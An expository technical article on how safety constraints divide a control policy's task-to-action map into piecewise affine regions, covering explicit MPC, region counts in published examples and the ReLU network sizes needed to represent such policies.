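# Active safety constraints and the division of safe policies into pieces across tasks

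## Whether safety constraints split a policy into pieces that are hard to learn

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A simulated quadcopter, for example, might observe its position, tilt and speed, and set the thrust of its four rotors. Many agents now receive their *task* only at run time, so their policy must also take the task as an input. The task may be a target position for the quadcopter, a matrix that sets how much each kind of error matters, or a written instruction to a language-model agent, such as a request to open a customer account. The *task-to-action map* is the function that takes a task and the current state and returns the action the agent should use.

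Nobody can train an agent on every task, so it must also handle tasks it has not seen. How well it does on these is called *generalisation across tasks*. For example, a quadcopter that has practised flying to fifty points may have to fly to a fifty-first. If the agent learned by copying a teacher, researchers can measure generalisation by the *imitation error*, the distance between the agent's output and the teacher's on the same input.

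A *constraint* is a condition that the action must meet in every task, such as keeping every rotor within its maximum thrust. Safety requirements often take this form. Control engineers showed around 2000 that constraints can break the task-to-action map into many pieces, each with its own formula. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) found that agents that copied a safe teacher did markedly worse on new tasks than those that copied an unsafe one. Together, these results suggest the conjecture that safe behaviour transfers badly because constraints leave the network with too many pieces to learn.

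### One task, two constraints

Let the task be a single number $t$. With no safety requirement the right action is simply $u = t$. Now require $u$ to lie between −1 and 1. The best safe action is the allowed number closest to $t$, that is, the solution of

$$\min_u \,(u-t)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad -1 \le u \le 1,$$

which is

$$u^*(t) = \begin{cases} -1 & t \le -1 \\ t & -1 < t < 1 \\ 1 & t \ge 1. \end{cases}$$

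A constraint is *active* when the best action meets it with equality. *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2024) defines a constraint $f(x) \le 0$ as active at $y$ if $f(y) = 0$. At $t = 3$ the best action is 1, so the upper limit is active and holds the agent back. At $t = 0.5$ neither limit is active, and removing both would not change the best action. The *active set* is the set of constraints active for a given task, which is {upper} at $t = 3$ and empty at $t = 0.5$.

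All tasks with the same active set form a *critical region*. If the cost is quadratic and the constraints are linear, the solution changes linearly with the parameters inside each region, as Beylunioğlu, Pirnia and Duimering (2025) explain in *Partially-Supervised Neural Network Model For Quadratic Multiparametric Programming*. The clipping example has two constraints, which allow four conceivable active sets, but it has only three critical regions because $u$ cannot equal −1 and 1 at once.

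The result is a *piecewise affine* function: on each piece the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Two constraints have turned one piece into three. They have not made the map any steeper, though. Its *Lipschitz constant*, the steepest rate at which the output can change as the input changes, is the largest value of

$$\frac{|u^*(t_1) - u^*(t_2)|}{|t_1 - t_2|}$$

over all pairs of different tasks. That value is 1 for the clipped map and was already 1 for $u = t$. Nor does anything jump: at $t = 1$ the middle formula and the outer formula both give 1.

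A *ReLU network* can reproduce this map exactly. Such a network consists of units that output $\max(0, x)$, and it therefore computes a continuous piecewise affine function. For functions of one variable, *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a recipe that spends one unit on each change of slope. Here the slope goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so two units are enough:

$$u^*(t) = -1 + \max(0,\, t+1) - \max(0,\, t-1).$$

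### The same structure in real controllers

*Model predictive control* (MPC) is a common way to control a system under hard limits. At every step, a computer plans a short sequence of actions by solving a constrained optimisation problem, applies the first action, and then plans again. *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (Bemporad, 2000) showed that for linear systems with limits on inputs and states, the MPC control law is piecewise linear and continuous, and gave an algorithm for computing it in advance. The journal version is *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (2002).

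This method is called *explicit MPC*. The controller stores a list of critical regions with one formula for each. As MathWorks' *Explicit MPC* describes, at run time the controller finds the region that contains the current input, looks up two constants, and evaluates a linear function. The input includes the reference value, which is the target the system should track. A target is a task in the sense used here, so the stored list is a task-to-action map. Explicit MPC does not allow changes to the cost weights at run time, so it cannot handle a task that consists of a new cost matrix.

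Even a small system can have a control law with many pieces. Pfrommer and colleagues plot one with 261 pieces for a toy system with two state variables, one bounded input and a planning horizon of ten steps. That is still far fewer than the number of conceivable active sets, since ten steps with six limits each give sixty inequalities, which have about $10^{18}$ subsets.

Critical regions and pieces are almost the same. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines the number of pieces as the smallest number of connected open sets that cover the domain and on each of which the function is affine. Two neighbouring critical regions with the same formula therefore count as one piece.

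### Three claims inside the conjecture

The conjecture bundles three claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

- **Counting.** Constraints multiply the pieces of the task-to-action map. In the worst case the growth is exponential, as *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) notes for explicit MPC. Real tasks may never reach most of those pieces.
- **Network size.** A map with many pieces needs a large network. Every continuous piecewise affine function has an exact ReLU network, according to a result that *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) restates, so the open matter is how big that network has to be and how much smaller it can get if small errors are tolerable.
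- **Learning.** A map with many pieces is harder to learn from a sample of tasks and to fill in for the rest. This could be true even if a small network could hold the map, because training might never find the right weights.

Beylunioğlu and colleagues make the strongest case for the conjecture. They argue that for a network to match a piecewise linear function without any error, the layer must have as many units as the function has linear segments, and the training data must include a minimum number of points on every segment. They add that sampling only the boundary points of each region in an $n$-dimensional domain already takes $2^n$ points. These requirements would make a policy with thousands of regions impractical to learn from examples, but they are requirements for an exact match. The unit count also depends on the exact set-up, since the clipping formula above produces three segments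 from two ReLU units plus a constant. An agent usually needs only to be close to the teacher, and the number of pieces may be the wrong measure of how hard that is.

### Pieces, steepness and jumps

The number of pieces in a task-to-action map and its steepness are different properties, and either can be large while the other is small. Suppose a map on the interval from −1 to 1 has a thousand equal pieces, with slopes that alternate between 0.9 and 1. A learner that ignores the pieces and fits one straight line of slope 0.95 is never wrong by more than 0.0001. The map $u = 100t$, from task $t$ to action $u$, has only one piece, but an error of 0.01 in reading the task changes the action by 1.

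Steepness has the clearer link to generalisation. Take a new task at distance $\delta$ from the nearest training task. Between the two, the learner's output can drift by at most $\alpha\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the learner's Lipschitz constant, and the teacher's output by at most $\alpha^*\delta$. The error on the new task is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{train}} + (\alpha + \alpha^*)\,\delta,$$

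with $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ the error on the training task. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (2021) has a theorem of this form for policies that copy an expert across states. The number of pieces does not occur in the bound. The theory of Slutzky and colleagues also concerns steepness. It varies the cost matrix and asks for robustness against disturbances, and since it imposes no inequality limits on states or actions, it contains no active sets at all.

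The number of pieces can still affect the error, because the bound is only an upper limit. If a learner knows the clipped map at tasks spaced 0.1 apart and joins the known points with straight lines, it makes no error in any gap that lies within one piece. In a gap that contains a kink, where the slope changes by 1, its error can reach a quarter of the spacing, or 0.025. More pieces mean more gaps with kinks, which raises the average error but not the worst error. With many task dimensions, the training tasks lie far apart and can miss whole regions.

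Kinks can also matter because an imitator's action changes the next state, so errors feed back. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the closed loop can become unstable if the expert switches from one piece to another and the learner misses the switch. Their argument is about how abruptly the slope changes, not how many times it changes.

Jumps are the worst case for a learner. Suppose we reverse the clipping example, so that the agent must keep $u$ *outside* the interval between −1 and 1, as if an obstacle stood there. The closest allowed action is 1 for a task slightly above 0 and −1 for a task slightly below. Two tasks can then be arbitrarily close and still need actions two units apart, so the Lipschitz constant is infinite. No ReLU network can match this map exactly, because its output is always continuous and it has to bridge the gap with a very steep segment. The map has four pieces,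 one more than the clipped map. *Bifurcation Models* (2026) argues that training labels which switch arbitrarily between several valid solutions force steep boundaries on a network and harm generalisation. Its experiment alternates between two solutions over a growing number of intervals, so pieces and jumps increase together and their effects cannot be separated.

### What the existing evidence can settle

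No published study appears to have tested the whole conjecture directly. A direct test would add constraints step by step while holding the system, the network and the number of training tasks fixed. It would also count the regions, check that the map does not get steeper, and measure the imitation error on new tasks. Several studies do parts of this test.

The closest thing to a test of the learning claim comes from work on power grids. In *Constraint-Informed Active Learning for End-to-End ACOPF Optimization Proxies*, Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the cheapest way to run a grid within its physical limits. They noticed that many badly predicted cases had active sets that were rare in the training data, so they chose new training cases by predicted active set. On a grid with 89 nodes, this method reached 90% of the final performance four rounds sooner and needed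 at least 1,200 fewer solved cases. On grids with 300 and 1,354 nodes, it reached that level at least two rounds sooner. The method also reduced the largest errors.

Their small example shows why this is still not evidence about the *number* of pieces. A cheap generator supplies up to 40 units of power at a price of 10 each, and an expensive one supplies any further demand at 30. A network trained mostly on demand below the limit estimated the cost of 40.51 units at about 403.5, when the true cost is about 415.3. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but only this order fits its prices and its reported improvement of 43%.) The cost curve has only one kink, and the network failed because it had few examples beyond the kink and because the curve is three times as steep there.

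*Learning Approximate Solutions to Multiparametric Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2026) does vary the number of constraints, though only incidentally. It trains ReLU networks on games in which several players optimise under shared limits. As the games grow from 48 to 96 constraints, the error stays at about 0.06 when the task has two parameters and rises from 0.126 to 0.317 when it has four. However, the number of players also doubles, and the error is a sum over players. The error per player halves in the two-parameter games and rises modestly, from 0.063 to 0.079, in the four-parameter games. The networks also get bigger, so these results are very weak evidence for or against the conjecture.

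Results on the choice of training examples help to separate the claim about network size from the claim about learning. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026) trains a network with layers of 20 and 10 units on an MPC law with 80 inequalities, whose input combines the state, the target and the previous action. With 100,000 random examples, the network's worst error was about 0.40. With 2,000 examples, half of them picked where the current error was largest, the same network's worst error was 0.065. The network could evidently represent a much better policy than it learned from random examples, so its size was not the limit. However, the experiment did not vary the number of constraints, so it does not show whether the regions caused random sampling to do so poorly.

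Theorems are certain, but they tend to cover the worst case or exact representation. Zanotti (2025), in *Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in $\mathbb{R}^2$*, proved that for piecewise affine functions of two variables, the number of neurons need only grow in proportion to the number of pieces. This is an upper limit on the network size needed, and showing that many pieces *require* a large network would take a lower limit. Even a lower limit would not show what training finds. Randomly initialised deep networks have, on average, far fewer pieces than their size permits, according to *Mathematical theory of deep learning*. Sampling studies of power grids can correct the worst-case counts by recording which active sets occur under realistic demand, but counting active sets does not test how hard a policy is to learn.

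Benchmarks of language models are the furthest from the mathematics. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) trains models to follow several instructions at once, and its untrained baseline satisfied every constraint in fewer than 10% of prompts that contained four. Critical regions aren't needed to explain this result, since a model that met each constraint independently with probability 0.56 would also meet all four less than 10% of the time. Nobody has defined critical regions for text instructions, so a falling score shows that more rules are harder to follow together but doesn't show why.

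## How constraints divide the space of tasks into regions

The counting claim is the only part of the conjecture supported by a theorem. For a linear system with linear limits and a quadratic cost, a few lines of algebra show that each active set gives one formula for the action and one region where that formula holds. The algebra also shows which kinds of task the theorem covers, and these exclude some tasks that matter in practice.

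### From a control problem to a list of formulas

Take a cart at position $x$ on a line, which can move by at most 1 per step in either direction. The controller plans two moves, $u_0$ and $u_1$, and the cost penalises both large moves and positions far from 0:

$$\min_{u_0,u_1}\ \tfrac12\left(u_0^2+u_1^2+x_1^2+x_2^2\right),\qquad x_1=x+u_0,\quad x_2=x_1+u_1.$$

Substituting the expressions for $x_1$ and $x_2$ into the cost leaves $u_0$ and $u_1$ as the only unknowns. The position $x$ is now a *parameter*, a number that stays fixed while the computer solves the problem but differs from one solve to the next.

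Tøndel and Johansen, in *Complexity Reduction in Explicit Linear Model Predictive Control*, set out the general derivation. Write $\theta$ for the vector of parameters. If there were no limits, the best plan would be a linear function of $\theta$, namely $-H^{-1}F^\top\theta$, where the matrices $H$ and $F$ come from the dynamics and the cost weights. For the cart this plan is $u_0=-3x/5$ and $u_1=-x/5$. Let $z$ be the difference between the actual plan and this unlimited one. The problem then takes the form

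$$\min_z\ \tfrac12 z^\top H z\quad\text{subject to}\quad Gz\le W+S\theta,$$

which control engineers call a *multiparametric quadratic program*. Each of the $q$ rows of $G$ is one constraint, and $z$ has $n$ entries, one for each planned action. The parameter only shifts the limits on the right-hand side.

A plan is optimal exactly when it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, for some vector of multipliers $\lambda$ with one entry per constraint:

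$$Hz+G^\top\lambda=0,\qquad \lambda\ge0,\qquad Gz\le W+S\theta,\qquad \lambda_i\,(G_iz-W_i-S_i\theta)=0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda_i$ measures how fast the cost would fall if we loosened constraint $i$. The last condition makes $\lambda_i$ zero whenever constraint $i$ is inactive.

Now suppose we know the active set $A$, and let $G_A$, $W_A$ and $S_A$ be the rows that belong to it. The first condition gives $z=-H^{-1}G_A^\top\lambda_A$. The active constraints hold with equality, so $G_Az=W_A+S_A\theta$. If the rows of $G_A$ are linearly independent, we can solve these two equations:

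$$\lambda_A=-(G_AH^{-1}G_A^\top)^{-1}(W_A+S_A\theta),$$
$$z=H^{-1}G_A^\top(G_AH^{-1}G_A^\top)^{-1}(W_A+S_A\theta).$$

Every matrix here is constant, so both $z$ and the planned actions are affine in $\theta$. The formula stays valid as long as the plan also satisfies the inactive constraints and the multipliers $\lambda_A$ are nonnegative. These conditions are linear inequalities in $\theta$, so together they define a convex polyhedron, called the critical region of $A$.

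If the cart's only active constraint is the lower limit on the first move, then $u_0=-1$, and minimising over the second move gives $u_1=(1-x)/2$. The multiplier is $\tfrac32x-\tfrac52$, which is non-negative when $x\ge 5/3$. The second move stays above −1 until $x=3$, so the region for this active set runs from 5/3 to 3. The other regions can be found the same way.

| Position | Active limits | $u_0$ | $u_1$ |
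|---|---|---|---|
| $x\le-3$ | upper on both moves | $1$ | $1$ |
| $-3\le x\le-5/3$ | upper on the first | $1$ | $-(1+x)/2$ |
| $-5/3\le x\le5/3$ | none | $-3x/5$ | $-x/5$ |
| $5/3\le x\le3$ | lower on the first | $-1$ | $(1-x)/2$ |
| $x\ge3$ | lower on both moves | $-1$ | $-1$ |

Of the sixteen subsets of the four constraints, five produce a region. MPC applies only the first move of each plan before it plans again, and the first move has three formulas across the five regions. The cart follows the policy $-3x/5$, clipped at −1 and 1, so its formula stays the same across two of the four borders between regions.

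### Why the pieces join up

The affine formulas on neighbouring regions agree at their shared border. The matrix $H$ is positive definite, so the cost is strictly convex and each $\theta$ has exactly one optimal plan. Both formulas give an optimal plan on the border, so they must give the same one. At $x=5/3$, for instance, both formulas for the second move give −1/3.

Bemporad (2015), in *A Multiparametric Quadratic Programming Algorithm with Polyhedral Computations*, states in full the 2002 theorem behind explicit MPC. The parameters for which a feasible plan exists form a polyhedron, and the optimal plan there is a continuous piecewise affine function of the parameters. Since this function has finitely many pieces, it has a finite Lipschitz constant, equal to the steepest slope among them.

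This argument requires the cost to be strictly convex. Suppose the agent picks $u$ between −1 and 1 to minimise $-tu$, which has no curvature. The best action is 1 for every positive task $t$ and −1 for every negative one, so the policy jumps at 0. Adding $\tfrac12\varepsilon u^2$ to the cost removes the jump, and the policy becomes $t/\varepsilon$ clipped at ±1. This policy is continuous and has three pieces, the middle one with slope $1/\varepsilon$. A weakly curved cost can therefore make a policy very steep without adding regions. The argument also requires the set of allowed actions to be convex, and an obstacle in the middle of the set makes it non-convex.

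### How many regions there can be

Since each region has its own active set, $q$ constraints allow at most $2^q$ regions. The number of planned actions $n$ gives a lower ceiling. Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2026), in *MPR*, point out that at most $n$ constraints can be active at once if the problem is not degenerate, because $n$ independent equations already fix all $n$ entries of the plan. The number of regions is then at most

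$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{q}{i}.$$

With 20 constraints and five planned actions, this bound is 21,700, compared with $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ subsets. For fixed $n$, the bound grows like $q^n$, which is polynomial in the number of constraints. But in MPC, a longer horizon adds both planned actions and constraints, so the bound still grows exponentially with the horizon.

Limits usually come in pairs, an upper and a lower limit on the same quantity, and the two cannot both be active. With $p$ such pairs the ceiling drops to $\sum_{i\le n}\binom{p}{i}2^i$. Some small problems have that many regions. Tøndel and Johansen computed the regions for a laboratory model helicopter with two rotors, with limits on the power of each rotor and on two rates of motion. A one-step plan has two entries and four pairs of limits, so the ceiling is $1+8+24=33$, and they report 33 regions. With a three-step plan the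 ceiling is 94,449, and they report 2,528.

A policy can have exponentially many regions and still be simple to represent. Suppose the task is a target for $m$ actions, the cost is the squared distance to that target, and each action must lie between −1 and 1. Each action is then at its lower limit, at its upper limit or free, independently of the others. This gives $3^m$ regions, all of which occur. There are 81 for four rotors and 59,049 for ten actions. Yet the policy applies the clipped map to each action separately, and two ReLU units per action reproduce it.

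The count also depends on how many numbers describe the task. If a single number moves the target along a straight line, the formula for each action changes at most twice, and the agent meets at most $2m+1$ of the $3^m$ regions. With two numbers, the maximum is $2m^2+1$.

A one-number task does not always keep the count low, though. The *lasso* is a statistical method that fits data with $p$ explanatory variables and charges a penalty $\tau$ for large coefficients. The part of the data that it leaves unexplained is the vector $r$ that solves

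$$\min_r\ \tfrac12\lVert r-y\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad-\tau\le a_j^\top r\le\tau,\qquad j=1,\dots,p,$$

where $y$ holds the data and $a_j$ the values of variable $j$. This is a strictly convex quadratic program with $2p$ constraints, whose limits depend linearly on the single number $\tau$. Mairal and Yu (2012), in *Complexity Analysis of the Lasso Regularization Path*, proved that the solution can have as many as $(3^p+1)/2$ linear pieces as $\tau$ varies. Ten variables can thus give 29,525 pieces along one line. No higher number is possible, because there are $3^p$ combinations of active limits and a combination and its mirror image cannot both occur.

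The lasso's constraints interact, unlike the box's. When the variables overlap in what they explain, a constraint can switch between active and inactive many times as $\tau$ falls. Mairal and Yu had to construct special data to reach the maximum number of pieces. They also proved that, even in the worst case, a path with on the order of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ linear pieces is enough to keep the relative error in the objective within $\varepsilon$.

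### How many regions published examples have

Measured region counts are far below the upper bounds. Tøndel and Johansen also solved the *double integrator*, a mass pushed along a line with limits on the force and its speed. *Accelerating online MPC with partial explicit information and linear storage complexity* (Jost and Mönnigmann) uses the same kind of system with different limits and a much longer horizon. *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* (Mihai, Stoican and colleagues, 2025) enumerates the regions of a system with four states and two inputs. *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* (Jiang, Oravec and colleagues, 2019) counts them for a row of vehicles joined by springs and dampers.

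| System | States | Horizon | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 1, 5, 10, 15 | 5, 51, 191, 437 |
| Double integrator, other limits | 2 | 40 | 3,012 |
| One vehicle | 2 | 10, 20, 50 | 58, 84, 144 |
| Two vehicles | 4 | 10 | 2,244 |
| Three vehicles | 6 | 10 | 4,247 |
| System with two inputs | 4 | 6, 10, 15 | 365, 2,521, 7,819 |
| Model helicopter | 6 | 1, 3 | 33, 2,528 |

The double integrator has about $2N^2$ regions for a horizon of $N$ steps. This formula is accurate to within 5% from $N=5$ to $N=15$, and for the 40-step problem it gives 3,200 regions where Jost and Mönnigmann found 3,012. The upper bounds grow much faster over the same range. At 15 steps, even the bound that allows for paired limits is about $9\times10^{12}$, and the 244 constraints of the 40-step problem have about $3\times10^{73}$ subsets. The problem with two parameters and a box of limits also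 had roughly $2m^2$ regions. The similarity may be partly coincidence, since the dynamics tie the planned moves together, but it suggests that a low-dimensional state limits the number of regions.

Bemporad instead writes that the complexity typically grows exponentially with the number of constraints and that the number of parameters is less critical. The examples above do not show exponential growth when only the horizon lengthens. In Mihai and colleagues' four-state system, each of the last three steps of horizon added between 1,100 and 1,160 regions, so growth was nearly linear. Enlarging the system made more difference. In Jiang and colleagues' example, a second vehicle multiplied the number of regions by 39, although a third less than doubled it. None of these examples changes the number of states while keeping the constraints fixed, so they cannot separate the effect of states from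 that of constraints.

Even systems of the same size can have very different numbers of regions. Mihai and colleagues also tested ten demanding random systems, three of which had four states, two inputs and a 15-step horizon, like the system in the table. Those three had 16,101, 18,016 and 51,577 regions, compared with 7,819 for the system in the table.

Most candidate active sets do not become regions. In the four-state system at 15 steps, the algorithm examined 1.23 million candidates and kept 0.64% of them. At six steps, it kept 1.48%.

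Many of the regions that do exist are tiny. Tøndel and Johansen remark on this for the double integrator, and it matters for an agent that learns from random examples, because few examples will land in a tiny region and few new tasks will either. Falsone and colleagues turned this into an algorithm. It draws random parameters, computes the region around each draw that falls outside the known regions, and stops after a long enough run of draws without a new region. For the unseen regions to have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\beta$, the length $L$ of that final run must satisfy

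$$L\ \ge\ \frac{\log\beta-\log n_r}{\log(1-\varepsilon)},$$

where $n_r$ is the number of regions. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=10^{-6}$, a problem with 437 regions needs a final run of 1,980 draws, and one with 57,982 regions needs about 2,470. The total number of draws can grow much faster, since every discovery restarts the run. But the formula does show that a sample can cover 99% of the probability without anyone having found every region.

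### Similar behaviour with far fewer regions

Engineers who need a small controller often restrict the plan, for instance by holding the input constant over several steps. Tøndel and Johansen tried this on the double integrator with a 15-step horizon. Allowing four free moves instead of 15 reduced the number of regions from 437 to 41. The control input, which ranges from −1 to 1, differed from the exact input by 0.0024 on average and by 0.09 at most. With two free moves, there were 17 regions and the largest difference rose to 0.30.

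For the helicopter, a controller that looked 50 steps ahead but chose only one constant setting for its inputs had 49 regions. In simulation it clearly outperformed the exact three-step controller, which had 2,528. A policy's quality is evidently only loosely related to its number of pieces.

A policy with many regions can still be fast to evaluate. Tøndel and Johansen built a search tree that finds the right region among 437 with at most 12 comparisons, and the tree's depth grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of regions.

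Jiang and colleagues replaced the large map with a controller that alternates between small explicit maps, with 432 regions in total, and a linear step that coordinates their results. The same regions work for any number of vehicles and any horizon. The plan is only approximate after a finite number of rounds, but it converges to the exact one with more rounds, so repeated use of a few hundred regions can come close to a map with many thousands.

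Jost and Mönnigmann describe the regions themselves more compactly by storing, for each constraint, the set of states where it is active. Their problem has 244 such sets, which overlap, and the sets that contain a given state determine which of the 3,012 regions it is in. An agent that learned to tell whether a state is in each of the 244 sets would not have to learn the 3,012 regions separately. However, the sets can have awkward shapes, and no one has shown that a network trained on examples learns this description.

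### Far fewer regions in continuous time

Lamakani and Pistikopoulos (2026), in *Multiparametric continuous-time optimal control via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, argue that much of the number of regions is an artefact of dividing time into steps. They solved two small problems directly in continuous time and found five regions in each. When they divided time into five steps, each problem had 11 regions. The first problem had 61 regions with 30 steps, and the second had 41 with 20 steps.

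The paper describes this growth as combinatorial, but every count it reports equals $2N+1$ for $N$ steps, which is linear. This is because, in both problems, either no limit is active or one of two limits is active from the start and may release later. On a grid of $N$ steps, the release can come after any step, so there are $N$ active sets for each limit and one with no active limit. In continuous time, the regions distinguish only whether a limit releases during the horizon or stays active to the end, so there are two regions for each limit and one with no active limit.

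The reduction therefore comes largely from defining a region differently. One continuous-time region covers a whole range of release times, and its formula is no longer affine. In the first problem, the release time for a state $x_0$ between −0.93 and −0.5 is $\ln\frac{1}{2(1+x_0)}$, and the plan contains exponentials of time. Lamakani and Pistikopoulos acknowledge that the borders can also be curved in more complicated problems.

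For an agent that applies only the first action, neither 5 nor 61 is the relevant number. At time zero the continuous-time solution of the first problem is

$$u(0)=\begin{cases}-1-x_0&x_0\le-0.5\\x_0&-0.5\le x_0\le0.5\\1-x_0&x_0\ge0.5,\end{cases}$$

which has three affine pieces. The other regions differ only in what the controller plans to do later.

### Constraints that leave the policy simpler

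Adding a constraint does not always add pieces. Some constraints are redundant, such as $u\le2$ when $u\le1$ already applies. Jost and Mönnigmann point out that deleting a constraint that is never active does not change the solution. Other constraints only remove tasks. In Lamakani and Pistikopoulos' first problem, the limit $u\le2$ sets the lowest starting state for which a feasible plan exists, about −1.27 in continuous time, but is not active in the interior of any region.

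Tight constraints can undo the division that looser ones create. Suppose the tasks lie between −1 and 1, and the agent chooses the action $u$ closest to the task within the limits $-b\le u\le b$. For $b\ge1$ the limits never change the choice, so the policy is one piece. For $b$ between 0 and 1 it has three pieces. At $b=0$ the agent can only do nothing, so the policy is one piece again. This policy is safe and trivial to learn, but useless. A study that finds a heavily constrained policy easy to learn should therefore also check how much of the task the agent still performs.

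The effect on steepness depends on whether the limits vary between tasks. If they are the same for every task, the constrained plan is the point in a fixed convex set closest to the unconstrained plan, with distance measured through $H$. Replacing two plans with their closest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them. Fixed limits can therefore divide the map into more pieces, but they cannot make it steeper in that measure.

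Limits that depend on the state can make a safe policy steeper. The first problem of Lamakani and Pistikopoulos bounds the sum $x+u$, so the permitted range of $u$ shifts with $x$. In the five-step version, the last planned action has a slope of 0.153 where no limit is active and −3.84 where one is active throughout, about 25 times as steep. The first action's slope changes much less, from 0.815 to −1. Since a learner's error on new tasks depends on steepness, a safety limit's dependence on the state may deserve more attention than the number of regions the limit creates.

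### From states to tasks

The original theorem treats the current state as the parameter, whereas generalisation across tasks concerns a parameter that describes the task. The theorem also applies to a task parameter whenever the task, like the state, enters the problem through the linear part of the cost or the right-hand side of the constraints.

A target meets this condition. If the cart should approach position $r$ instead of 0, the cost contains $(x_1-r)^2$ and $(x_2-r)^2$, and $x-r$ replaces $x$ in every formula. The first move becomes $\tfrac35(r-x)$ clipped at ±1, which is piecewise affine in the target. A limit also meets the condition. If the task sets the largest permitted move $b$, the first move is $-b$ once $x$ exceeds $5b/3$, and the borders remain straight lines in the plane of $x$ and $b$. Bemporad lists targets, limits, measured disturbances and the previous input among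 the possible parameters. In his example of a typical tracking problem, the parameters are the state, the target and the previous input, and the control law is continuous and piecewise affine in all of them together.

Cost weights are different. Suppose the task sets a weight $\rho$ on the size of the cart's moves, so that the cost contains $\rho(u_0^2+u_1^2)$. Where no limit is active, the first move is now

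$$u_0=-\frac{2\rho+1}{\rho^2+3\rho+1}\,x,$$

which is a ratio of polynomials in $\rho$. The border where the move reaches its limit is the curve $x=(\rho^2+3\rho+1)/(2\rho+1)$. The reason is that $\rho$ changes the matrix $H$, and $H$ enters the solution through its inverse. A task that tilts a wall changes the matrix $G$ and has a similar effect. Active sets still divide the space of tasks, and $2^q$ still limits how many there are, but the pieces are curved. One active set may also cover several separate areas, in which case the number of connected pieces can exceed the number of active sets. This is why explicit MPC cannot accept new cost weights at run time.

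In Slutzky and colleagues' theory, tasks are cost matrices, so the piecewise affine theorem would not describe the map from tasks to actions even with added limits on the actions.

Curved constraints also divide the space of tasks into regions. Diangelakis, Pappas and Pistikopoulos (2018), in *On multiparametric/explicit NMPC for Quadratically Constrained Problems*, show that quadratic constraints lead to a piecewise non-linear control law. The first-order expansion behind the affine formulas is exact only if the constraints are linear and the objective is at most quadratic.

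A two-dimensional example shows how this affects the number of regions. Let the task be a target $t$ in the plane, and let the agent choose the closest action of length at most 1. This policy has two regions. Inside the unit circle the action equals $t$, and outside it the action is $t/\lVert t\rVert$, which is a curved function of the task. Replacing the circle with a regular 100-sided polygon whose corners lie on it makes all constraints linear again and the map piecewise affine, but the map now has 201 regions: one for the interior, 100 for the sides and 100 for the corners. The two policies never differ by more than about 0.03, and both have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The way the engineer writes the limit can therefore change the number of regions a hundredfold on its own.

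## What size of neural network a policy with many regions needs

The size of the network depends on how closely it has to match the policy. General methods for matching a policy exactly produce networks that grow with the number of pieces, although some policies with very many pieces can be matched exactly by tiny networks. If small errors are acceptable, there are size bounds that depend on the policy's steepness and number of inputs, but not on the number of pieces.

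### Exact networks from convex functions

ReLU units can compute maxima, because $\max(a,b)=b+\max(0,a-b)$. The largest of several affine functions is always convex, which for a single input means that its slope never falls as the input grows. Most policies bend both ways and so are not convex. But every continuous piecewise affine function is the difference of two convex ones. For the clipped map, the split is

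$$u^*(t)=\max(-1,t)-\max(0,t-1).$$

With a single input, the split is easy to find because every upward bend goes into the first function and every downward bend into the second. *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC* (Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka, 2020) gives an example with five pieces, whose slopes are 0, −3/2, 1/2, 3 and 1. The slope rises twice and falls twice, so each convex function has two bends and three pieces.

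Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, used this split to work out how large a network must be to hold any explicit MPC law. For each action, one network computes the first convex function and another computes the second. Such a network can build up its maximum one affine function at a time. If $m_k$ is the largest of the first $k$ functions, then

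$$m_{k+1}=f_{k+1}+\max(0,\,m_k-f_{k+1}).$$

Each layer therefore adds one more affine function. The layer needs one unit to do this and $n$ more to pass on the $n$ inputs, so the width is $n+1$ and the depth equals the number of affine functions. For a convex function with a thousand pieces, the network would be a thousand layers deep. Karg and Lucia tested this construction on an oscillator with a one-step horizon, whose policy has five regions. Each convex function had three regions, and networks with three layers of three units, trained on 1,000 random points, approximated them with a maximum error below 0.001.

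*Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions* (2022) gives a much shallower construction. A function with $q$ pieces needs at most $2\lceil\log_2 q\rceil+1$ layers and roughly $3q^2$ to $6q^2$ hidden units, regardless of the number of inputs. For 115 pieces, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45,792 hidden units. For functions with two inputs, the number of units in Zanotti's construction is only proportional to $q$.

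### Many regions from few switches

These sizes are sufficient, but a smaller network may also do. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, proved a bound in the other direction by counting pieces along a straight line through the input space. On each piece that reaches a layer, every unit in the layer can switch on or off at most once. A layer with $n_\ell$ units therefore multiplies the number of pieces by at most $n_\ell+1$, and a network with $L$ hidden layers can match $Q$ pieces along a line only if

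$$(n_1+1)(n_2+1)\cdots(n_L+1)\ \ge\ Q.$$

The worst-case lasso solution with ten variables has 29,525 pieces along a line. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 29,524 units to match it exactly, while one with three hidden layers needs at least 90. So in some problems, constraints force a shallow network to be large.

By contrast, the policy for a box of limits on ten actions has 59,049 regions, but clipping takes only two ReLU units per action, so 20 units reproduce the whole policy exactly. A network with one hidden layer needs at least that many by the bound of Qi and colleagues, because a line through the task space can cross up to 21 regions.

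The network stays small even if it has one output instead of ten. If that output adds up the ten clipped numbers with weights 1, 3, 9 and so on, each of the 59,049 regions has its own formula, and 20 units are still enough. The general construction allows about 11.6 billion units for a function with that many pieces.

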